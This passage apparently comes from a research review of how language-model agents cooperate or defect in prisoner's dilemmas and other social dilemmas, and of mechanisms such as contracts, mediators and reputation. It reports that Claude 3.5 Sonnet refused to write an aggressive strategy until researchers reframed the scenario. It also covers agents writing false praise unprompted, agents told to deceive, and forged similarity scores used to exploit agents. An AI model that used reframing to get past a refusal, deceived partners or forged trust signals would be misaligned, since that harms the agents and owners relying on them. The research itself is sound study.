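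The tournaments differed mainly in how soon a match was likely to end. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.9 | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| **25%** | 0.75 | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| **75%** | 0.25 | 95.7% | 2.2% |

Retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, so a selfish player has a reason to cooperate in the first two cases but not in the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash played accordingly, but GPT-4o-mini cooperated most in the third case. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but cooperated anyway, on the grounds that cooperating might build trust if the game went on.

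The same change in incentives thus greatly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's play but barely affected GPT-4o-mini's. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, selection eliminated GPT-4o-mini by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to 16. The only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that opens by defecting.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so small changes in the number of copies may be luck. In one tournament, where each match had a 25% chance of ending after every round and lasted about four rounds on average, the population never changed. They call this 25% chance a "sweet spot" for stability, but the scores may have been too close for any player to gain a copy. Their method rounds the number of copies to whole numbers, and a player with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12% above average.

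### The strategies behind the moves

A record of moves doesn't show what a model would have done against other opponents. So in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. They asked each question 50 times and called the moves L and R to avoid the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model's answers define a strategy, which they could test mathematically against any opponent.

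All five models produced strategies that cooperate with their own copies and are equilibria if the game never ends. GPT-4o played grim trigger, and Llama 3.3 70B played a forgiving version of Tit for Tat. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to win-stay, lose-shift. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, which defects only in the round after the other player has exploited it. GPT-5's strategy fell between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver.

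Forgiver is easy to exploit in a short game. An opponent that always defects gets 5, then 1, then 5 again, because Forgiver returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. In an endless game this averages 3 per round, the same as cooperating. If the game may end after any round, the opponent gains by defecting because the 5 comes first. When the chance of ending is 50% after each round, the opponent earns an average total of 7.33 by always defecting and 6 by cooperating. Forgiver averages 0.67 against the defector. Claude Sonnet 4 still played Forgiver when Pal and colleagues told it about that 50% chance.

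GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative as the expected game got shorter, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of the continuation probabilities tested. Llama 3.3 70B played grim trigger throughout, which was an equilibrium every time. A model's response to an incentive therefore doesn't always indicate how well it plays.

When Pal and colleagues announced that the game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five models still cooperated in every round, although defecting in the last would have gained them 2 points at no risk. GPT-5, the newest, defected only in the last round. Cooperation did not collapse in the earlier rounds, as theory predicts it would, but a platform would be unwise to rely on visiting agents to keep cooperating at the known end of a contract.

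Instructions had a larger effect than most changes to the rules. After Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected. An owner could therefore remove these models' default cooperation with an ordinary request to do well. Constant defection is a poor way to maximise points in a long game, since two agents that defect get 1 point each per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. "Be a saint" made four of the models cooperate unconditionally, which left them open to exploitation.

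Pal and colleagues also ran 30 small tournaments among the five models' strategies, and Claude Sonnet 4 won 23 of them. Its opponents were mostly willing to cooperate, so Forgiver lost little by returning to cooperation quickly. Against a permanent defector, Forgiver averages only 0.5 in a long game, while grim trigger averages almost 1.

### Selection among whole strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies instead of choosing single moves. Earlier research had found that models choosing move by move can miss patterns as simple as an opponent copying them. For each kind of prompt, a model wrote 25 strategies when told to be aggressive, 25 when told to be cooperative and 25 when told to be neutral. GPT-4o turned all the strategies into code, and they played matches of 1,000 rounds.

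With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round against one another and 2.09 against cooperative ones. Its cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones and 3.00 against one another. If a fraction *p* of opponents are cooperative and the rest aggressive, cooperative strategies earn more when

1.55(1 − *p*) + 3.00*p* > 1.81(1 − *p*) + 2.09*p*,

that is, when *p* is above about 22%. Cooperation could therefore spread from a minority, but not from a very small one.

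Willis and colleagues simulated small populations to see which attitude would take over. At each step, they replaced a random player with a copy of a player chosen with probability proportional to its payoff. They repeated this until every player had the same attitude. With the simplest prompt and equal starting numbers of each attitude, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in 14% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 4%.

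Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a direct description of the game, the same description followed by a request to criticise and rewrite the strategy, and a realistic scenario such as a trade negotiation. For each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the simulation ran 500 times from each starting population of 12 players. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

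| Starting population | Moves reversed | Aggressive share at the start | Runs won by aggression, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral** | None | 33% | 2% to 27% |
| **4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral** | 10% | 33% | 14% to 40% |
| **8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral** | None | 67% | 12% to 65% |
| **8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral** | 10% | 67% | 52% to 77% |

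With equal numbers and no mistakes, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations. In the other two, neutral strategies won slightly more often. The difference matters little, because the neutral strategies cooperated with one another at least 88% of the time under the direct prompt.

With mistakes and an aggressive majority, aggression won most runs in every combination. If all strategies earned the same, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so aggression would win 67% of the time by chance. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly exceeded that rate, with 73% and 77% under two of its prompts. One combination with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 70%, which is within the margin of error.

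Mistakes seem to weaken the advantage of cooperation more than they help aggression. In the 2025 study, a cooperative GPT-4o strategy facing another cooperative one earned 0.91 points a round more than an aggressive strategy would have. When 10% of moves went wrong, the advantage fell to 0.45. Chance then has more influence, and whichever attitude starts with a majority usually wins. The first wave of agents on a platform therefore matters, as does the accuracy of the records agents use to judge one another.

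The label "aggressive" can also mislead. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones scored 2.43 points a round against one another, up from 1.00. They also cooperated much more, and the gap in cooperation between the aggressive and cooperative sets shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that self-criticism may make aggression more viable, but a population of the rewritten aggressive strategies would still be far better off than one of permanent defectors.

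*Not a Monolith* (2026) applied the method to leading Chinese models and also found that cooperation was the most common outcome with equal numbers and no mistakes. The matching results support the idea that repetition produces cooperation, since in matches of 1,000 rounds retaliation leaves aggressive strategies little to gain. They are weaker evidence that the models have good character, because the experimenters asked for a third of the strategies to be cooperative. The neutral strategies are better evidence of the models' dispositions. When not asked to be kind, the models mostly wrote strategies that start by cooperating and then reciprocate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers sharing findings, until Willis and colleagues changed the scenario to commercial engineering.

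### Why hundreds of agents did worse

Willis and colleagues' study of hundreds of agents supports the opposite conclusion. In the February 2026 version, six models wrote strategies under exploitative or collective instructions, 512 of each. Then 512 simulated users chose among the models and instructions. The agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. The 64 most successful users kept their strategies, while the others mostly copied the choices of users who had earned more.

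The researchers used the public goods game, a collective risk game and a shared resource game. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the shared resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but they destroy it if they all take the maximum in a single round. The percentages give the population's final payoff on a scale from 0% for the worst possible group payoff to 100% for the best.

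| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | Exploitative instructions lead, 20% | Exploitative instructions lead, 12% |
| **Collective risk** | Exploitative instructions lead, 52% | Exploitative instructions lead, 20% |
| **Shared resource** | Collective instructions lead, 73% | Exploitative instructions lead, 5% |

Each result held in all 100 simulations. In groups of four, however, no combination of model and instruction reached three-quarters of the population, so "lead" means only that a combination was the most common after 200 generations. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the winner took over after 14 generations on average.

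Several differences from the two-player experiments could explain this. In a group of 64, nobody can punish one free-rider without hurting everybody, and a unit contributed in the public goods game returns only 1/32 of a unit to the player who gave it. Large groups are also less likely to consist only of cooperators. If half the population has collective instructions, one collective agent in eight will be in a group of four with only other collective agents, but this almost never happens in a group of 64.

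The games were also much shorter, at 20 rounds instead of 1,000. Each of Zúñiga Bolívar's populations used one model's strategies, while in the larger study six models competed and users could switch to whichever model exploited best. That was usually Claude Haiku 4.5, whose exploitative strategies defected consistently.

No experiment has varied each of these conditions separately, so their relative importance is unclear. The evidence is strongest for group size, because changing it alone switched the winners of the shared resource game from collective to exploitative. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) also found that group size altered how language models behaved together, although its agents played a coordination game in which they had no incentive to exploit each other.

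Willis and colleagues also reported that newer models tended to produce worse group outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. This may be partly because the newer models followed instructions better. Mistral 7B, an older model, wrote nearly the same strategies whether the instruction was exploitative or collective, so asking it to exploit others did little harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the clearest differences between their exploitative and collective strategies. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was an exception to the pattern, as its groups did well in the public goods game even when every user asked for exploitation.

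Some of the damage came from poor coordination rather than selfishness. In the collective risk game, several of GPT-5 Mini's strategies assumed that players would take turns contributing according to a schedule, although the prompt had ruled this out. When other players did not follow the schedule, which they had never been given, these strategies defected to punish them. Groups of 16 or more did extremely badly. Greater concern for others would not have given the players a shared schedule, but a platform could have published one.

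Willis and colleagues suggest using both approaches. Developers would build a bias towards collective welfare into their models, through training or default instructions, and system designers would add mechanisms to sustain cooperation. The bias seems fragile on its own, since users in the simulation abandoned collective agents that earned less. Selection can also favour cooperation if the rules change, as Tewolde and colleagues found when they added mechanisms to their games.

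### Do developers have a style?

Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded that each company's models had a "strategic fingerprint". In their last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time immediately after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three were small models, and their developers have since released several generations of successors, so the fingerprints are best read as describing those older models, not current ones.

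Later results do not rank the companies consistently. Zúñiga Bolívar found Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive of four models and GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative, which fits the earlier pattern. But in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had found OpenAI's GPT-4o the least cooperative of three models, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Pal and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4 notably forgiving, but in the study of hundreds of agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the most successful exploitative strategies.

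Models from the same company also differ. In Zúñiga Bolívar's populations with equal numbers and no mistakes, aggressive strategies won 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash under the direct prompt. With the realistic scenario, they won 19% for Pro and 24% for Flash. Each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so some apparent differences in disposition may be differences in programming.

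*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models increasingly agree on how to play competitive games, while their cooperation still varies between providers and generations. This would make sense if competitive games have a best answer that capable models find, whereas repeated dilemmas have many equilibria, so play depends more on habit. *Not a Monolith* similarly found that Chinese laboratories differ from one another and do not form a bloc.

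A model's size may also affect how often it defects. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post on a tournament with more than 100 models, reports that larger models defect less than smaller ones in the same series. The tournament had about 10,000 games, or roughly two for each pair of models, which is little evidence about any particular pair. A company choosing an agent would learn more by testing the exact model with the instructions it plans to use than by relying on the developer's reputation.

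### What a simple game can reveal about deployed agents

More experiments of this kind may reveal little about agents at work. A deployed agent rarely sees a table of payoffs or a choice between two moves. It reads messages, uses tools and may not recognize that it is in a dilemma. Models' training data also includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues found in 2025 that their models applied game-theoretic strategies even when the prompt described a trade negotiation and avoided the usual terms. The models' cooperation might reflect what textbooks recommend, and it might not carry over to situations that textbooks don't cover.

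Small choices by the experimenter can change the results too. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) examines how sensitive such simulations are to their design, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma among other cases, and proposes checks for robustness. Experiments on particular models can also be out of date almost as soon as they appear. The paper's four models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were no longer among the strongest when it was published in October 2026.

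Some results are also hard to interpret on their own. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) found that language models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies. But the paper does not name the models, and it reports their advantage in matches won, a measure that puts Tit for Tat at a disadvantage because it can never outscore its opponent in a match. The paper also compares the models with only ten people and contradicts itself about whether the models or the people adapted faster.

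Simple games are useful because researchers can control the conditions and theory predicts what a selfish player should do, so they can tell when a model has missed an incentive. If an agent on a real service sends too many requests, its owner may not know whether it is selfish, confused or badly programmed. Payne and Alloui-Cros could change only the chance of the game ending and see that Gemini 2.5 Flash responded while the other model did not. They also argue that memory alone cannot explain the play, since models faced unfamiliar opponents and referred to the time horizon and the opponent's behaviour when explaining their moves. Such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice, but the change in Gemini 2.5 Flash's play can be observed without them.

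Sensitivity to wording supports the objection but also partly answers it, because owners direct their agents in words and many will ask for something close to "maximise your points". If that sentence ends cooperation in an experiment, the same risk is worth testing for in the real product. Strategies written as code have a further advantage, since a developer can inspect them and run hundreds together before anyone deploys them.

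If this defence is right, experiments that vary the rules, the wording and the mix of players are more useful than another ranking. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports 3,950 games of a collective risk dilemma, with variations that include different levels of risk, plainer wording, a prompt without the hint to split costs equally, and groups that mix two different models. Researchers have yet to check whether an agent's behaviour in such a game predicts its behaviour in a realistic version of the same problem, such as sharing a service with limited capacity. Willis and colleagues call for tests in more realistic environments. Until researchers run them, a cooperation rate from a tournament is a poor forecast of how often deployed agents will cooperate.

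## Reputation, mediators and contracts tested on language models

When the same two agents play repeatedly, retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. A platform can also encourage cooperation by enforcing agreements, offering to make moves on agents' behalf, or showing each agent how its partner has treated others. CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, compared these mechanisms with repeated play, using the same models and games throughout.

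### Contracts, mediators and reputation in the prisoner's dilemma

A contract attaches payments to moves. Suppose A and B agree that a player who defects pays the other an amount *t*. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | *t*, 5 − *t* |
| **A defects** | 5 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

Any payment above 2, such as the 3 in the earlier example, makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. But the players must also accept the contract, which in CoopEval takes effect only if everyone signs it. A player that expects the other to sign gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it, so it signs. If it expects the other to refuse, its signature makes no difference. It is therefore still an equilibrium for both players to refuse the contract and defect.

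A mediator is a third party that plays for any agent that delegates its move. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for A and B if both delegate, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table gives A's payoffs.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

For A, delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. The players need no common currency, since nobody pays anybody. However, the result depends on the mediator defecting for an agent that delegates alone. If it cooperated instead, delegating would be no safer than cooperating unconditionally, and B could get 5 by defecting. Even the well-designed mediator gives A no reason to delegate if A expects B to defect, because A gets 1 either way.

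Reputation discourages defection because later partners can punish it. Suppose agents change partners every round, everyone can see who has defected, and everyone defects against a known defector. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 now and then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. This is the same trade-off as in repeated play with one partner, so the threshold for the continuation probability is again 0.5. If each agent knew only how others had treated it, the threshold would rise with the size of the population, as described earlier.

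Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, because the agents that reward or punish a player are not the ones it helped or harmed. Punishers can look like offenders, however. Suppose A defects against B, and C then punishes A by defecting. C's next partner, D, sees that C defected. If D knows nothing about A, it may punish C, and D's next partner may then punish D. If D also sees A's record, it can avoid this mistake by following a norm called standing, under which a player loses its good reputation only by defecting against someone who still has one.

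According to Tewolde and colleagues, players in the dilemma still do better by defecting if they only talk beforehand, if one of them commits to a move first, or if a third party can recommend moves but not make them.

### What the mechanisms can do in theory

CoopEval includes a theorem that covers repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. If every player strictly prefers some outcome of a game to one of its equilibria, each mechanism can give the players the payoffs of that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the threats behind it are credible. For repetition and reputation, the probability that play continues must also be high enough.

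The proof uses much the same threat for each mechanism. Players do their part in the better outcome as long as everyone else does, and otherwise return to the original equilibrium. For contracts, every player proposes the same agreement, under which any player that does its part collects a large payment from each of the others. Every player votes only for this agreement, signs it and cooperates. If a different agreement wins the vote or someone refuses to sign, they all play as they would have without a contract.

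The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, and defection by everyone remains one under all four mechanisms. The guarantee is also weaker if agents see only their partners' own records, or only the last few rounds. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium in those cases, but players might not want to carry out the threats that support it. In CoopEval's experiments, agents saw only the last three rounds, so the weaker guarantee applies to its tests of repetition and reputation.

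### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points and avoided the usual names of the games and moves. The models played:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a public goods game in which three players shared 1.5 times what they contributed
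- a short Traveler's Dilemma, the undercutting game described earlier
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns

Every combination of models played each game three times under each mechanism except reputation, which required changing partners. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

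The table converts the average payoffs in each game to a score from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. "Own record" shows an agent its partner's past rounds, and "full record" adds the past rounds of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. The last column gives the average after simulated selection pressure.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
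|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation, own record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | Not tested |
| **Reputation, full record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | Not tested |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

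Contracts were the only mechanism to score above 0.7 in every game. Their lead over repetition came mostly from the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. The two were close in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better in the trust game. Each combination was run only three times, so small differences mean little, but reputation came last among the mechanisms in all four games.

An average payoff can also hide an unequal split between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged about 1.78 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.85. Without payments, each player would get 1.5 if everyone contributed and 1 if nobody did. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but the payments clearly did more than deter free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

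### When users switch to better-scoring models

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who gradually moved to whichever models earned more. Without a mechanism, this shift eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that had often cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised the average to at least 0.99. They did not run this test on reputation, where an agent's results depend on a changing set of partners rather than a single match-up.

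This is the strongest evidence in CoopEval for incentive design. Selection pressure is a central objection to relying on cooperative dispositions, and here a change of rules made that pressure favour cooperation. However, the final scores mainly describe the models that survived, because selection replaced the models that used the mediator badly without improving how they used it. Under mediation, GPT-4o would still have scored only about 0.25 in the final population.

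Selection in the simulation was also limited to the original six models. Nobody had trained any of them to exploit the mechanisms, as a determined owner might. Tewolde lists tests with stronger and more deceptive agents among those still to be done.

### Why mechanisms that are equal in theory gave different results

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what has changed and use it to make a good decision. A contract puts the new incentive directly into the payoffs, and a mediator reduces the problem to deciding whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read several histories, work out what they imply about its partner and predict how future partners will interpret its own history.

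The models' behaviour fits this explanation. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in their reasoning 58% of the time, far more than under any other mechanism. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which removes much of the reward for a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score with own records fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer expected future should make a good reputation more valuable.

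Contracts and mediation also had the advantage that agents voted on one another's proposals, so one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval between 70% and 90% of the time. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediation scored below contracts at first and caught up under selection.

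Agents under reputation had no such vote and could not agree on which conduct deserved punishment. The missing vote may partly explain why reputation performed poorly. Letting agents choose a norm before play for interpreting one another's records would help test this.

CoopEval also tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and Tewolde warns against applying the ranking to whole families of mechanisms. The contracts were enforced perfectly and at no cost, which a real platform could not count on. A platform that can't collect payments might do better with a mediator, and one that can't control agents' moves might have to rely on records of past behavior.

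To help designers make such choices, Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on the summaries companies publish about their AI models. A card would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the version researchers tested and any safety failures they saw, such as collusion.

### Reputation through gossip

A different version of reputation worked much better. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a donation game in which one agent, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. Agents alternate between the two roles, and no pair meets twice. Only the recipient sees what the donor does, but it then posts a message about it for everyone to read.

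If donors help only those who have never refused, a donor that helps gives up *c* now and can expect *b* in the next round. If it values the next round at γ times the present one, helping is worthwhile when γ is at least *c*/*b*. For example, if *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, γ must be at least 0.25. In the experiments, γ was 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models. Without gossip, the four reasoning models never helped, and the most generous of the others, GPT-4o mini, helped 36% of the time. With gossip, all eight helped at least 60% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode always did. When the agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip. This suggests they were responding to the incentive rather than simply becoming more generous.

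Cooperation depended on the form of the messages. Recipients could write freely, in one of five tones, so they conveyed a judgement as well as a fact. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and didn't tell the agents which was good, cooperation fell sharply for most models. Several models still cooperated less than with free text even when they were told what the digits meant. A shared way of judging conduct may be what CoopEval's bare histories lacked.

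Other differences between the two studies probably favoured gossip. The donation game is simpler than most of CoopEval's games, and the agents received instructions on how to find an equilibrium. Without those instructions, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated fully, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 cooperated less. Each agent was also the donor only four times per run, which leaves little time for a reputation system to break down.

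Gossip still worked when one agent always refused to help and never posted anything. The others helped it much less than they helped one another, and the reasoning models criticised it in 92% of encounters. Cooperation also continued despite some false messages that agents wrote unprompted, such as praise for a donor that had refused to help. A group of agents that share an owner, praise one another and criticise rivals would be a harder test.

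### When agents remember too much

Reputation and repetition both need a record of the past, but a longer record can make agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They tested seven open models and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible record grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two past rounds visible and 21% with 80.

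Five of the seven models cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma once they could see one past round. Most of the decline in cooperation occurred in the other three games, where cooperation was already harder to sustain.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to old defections that remain in an agent's prompt. One defection and the retaliation it provokes can stay there for dozens of rounds and make further retaliation seem justified. To test this, they kept the record at 80 rounds in a trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so prompt length alone was not the cause. But the false record also made each partner look more trustworthy than it was, and any reciprocating agent would respond to that.

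Asking the models to reason before choosing often made the problem worse. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered directly but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues counteracted the decline in Mistral 7B by fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. Its cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose to at least 96% in all four games. Since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned simply to cooperate as much as it learned to think ahead.

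Shortening only one agent's memory would leave it open to exploitation. When an agent that saw two rounds played one that saw 80, the one with the longer memory cooperated less. With Llama 4 Scout in the trust game, the gap was 28 percentage points. A platform could instead limit how much history every agent sees. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two rounds of punishment reduce a defector's payoff by 2δ + 2δ², where δ is the probability that the game continues after each round. This is enough to cancel the defector's gain of 2 if δ is at least about 0.62. In a long relationship, agents can therefore forget most of the past and still deter defection, provided that mistakes are rare and partners stay the same.

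### Telling agents that they are alike

A platform could also tell agents how similar they are. Suppose A believes that if it switched from cooperating to defecting, B would do the same with probability *b* and would otherwise keep cooperating. Although *b* is a belief about the other player rather than a moral weight, the calculation is the same as for the partly universalising agent described earlier, so A keeps cooperating if *b* is at least 0.5.

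Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief should affect A's choice. Evidential decision theorists hold that A should treat its own choice as evidence of what B will do, while causal decision theorists hold that A should defect because its choice does not cause B's.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o's choices were close to random. The models reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the welfare of both players, so the score seems to have worked as an incentive.

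The main weakness is that many models responded to scores that meant nothing. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the prompt said the scores came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but when the meaningless score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An owner who could forge a high score could have its agent defect and collect a payoff of 5.

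Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests. Play based on answers to moral questions scored about 0.73 on CoopEval's scale, while play based on a difficult academic exam, on which the models' answers differed more, scored about 0.02. They also had models rate their own similarity to other models after seeing those models' answers, reasoning or both. The models tended to overestimate the similarity, and play based on their ratings scored between 0.40 and 0.80.

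In a rough comparison, Kundu and colleagues rank the best calculated similarity scores just above mediation. But they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition scored 0.77 and mediation 0.83, so similarity scores would rank below both. Similarity scores also worked less well in games with more than two players.

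### Payments between learning agents

Agents that learn by trial and error can pay each other to cooperate without first signing a contract. In one earlier method, two agents learned to reward each other's moves and came to cooperate, but giving a reward didn't lower the giver's own score, so the rewards created value from nothing. *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, by Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, set out to improve this method by taking each reward out of the giver's score.

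They considered two identical agents that start out alike and can see how likely the other is to cooperate. Suppose both already cooperate almost all the time. Raising the reward for cooperation by 1 costs the payer almost 1 per round. In return, it makes the partner slightly more inclined to cooperate, and a cooperator gains 3 whenever its partner cooperates instead of defecting. If α is the agents' learning rate and γ is the weight they give to the next round, mutual cooperation is stable when

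3α/(1 − γ) ≥ 1.

With γ at 0.99, the learning rate must be at least about 0.0033. Below that rate, each agent cuts its payments once the other cooperates, and cooperation declines again. The result may not hold for agents that differ or that cannot observe each other so closely.

Formal contracts avoid some of this instability by fixing the payments before play. Tewolde and colleagues cite work by Haupt and others on contracts between learning agents. Some versions of these contracts rule out every equilibrium that wastes part of the possible gain, but they can divide the gain very unequally. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a proof that players cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma by promising payments independently, which is one reason CoopEval requires every player to sign the contract.

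### Agents that can read each other's code

Suppose several owners each submit a program, and the programs can read one another. The programs form a program equilibrium if no owner would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the program described earlier, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, form such an equilibrium.

Language models can now write such programs and read those of others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first asked models whether each of 239 existing strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. This is accurate enough to recognise many cooperative programs, but an agent that relied on these predictions would still make harmful mistakes.

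Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Before each rewrite, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match. Later programs were simpler and relied more on the record of play, and many ended up close to Tit for Tat. The resulting cooperation is therefore better evidence for ordinary reciprocity than for program equilibrium.

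Each agent had one of three instructions: to maximise its points, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to deceive where that helped. Under simulated selection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost 2 points when the other took a coin of their colour. The agents told only to maximise their points took over this game from every starting mix. In both games, agents could see their opponents' complete programs, which competing companies may be unwilling to disclose.

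## Whether cooperative dispositions can be trained and whether they last

Cooperation mechanisms leave an agent's aims unchanged. Owners and developers can also try to change those aims by giving the agent a cooperative persona, rewarding moral choices in training, or training it to influence how its partners learn. All of these methods have produced cooperation in experiments. To be useful outside experiments, the cooperative disposition must also last when the agent meets defectors, plays unfamiliar games or is trained further.

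### Cooperative personas

The simplest method is to describe a character in the prompt. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one of 15 opening prompts. Some described an altruist, such as a selfless philanthropist, and others described a cooperative, competitive or selfish person. Control prompts contained a neutral description or none. The model then played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 against scripted partners. It also played the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much money to give the other.

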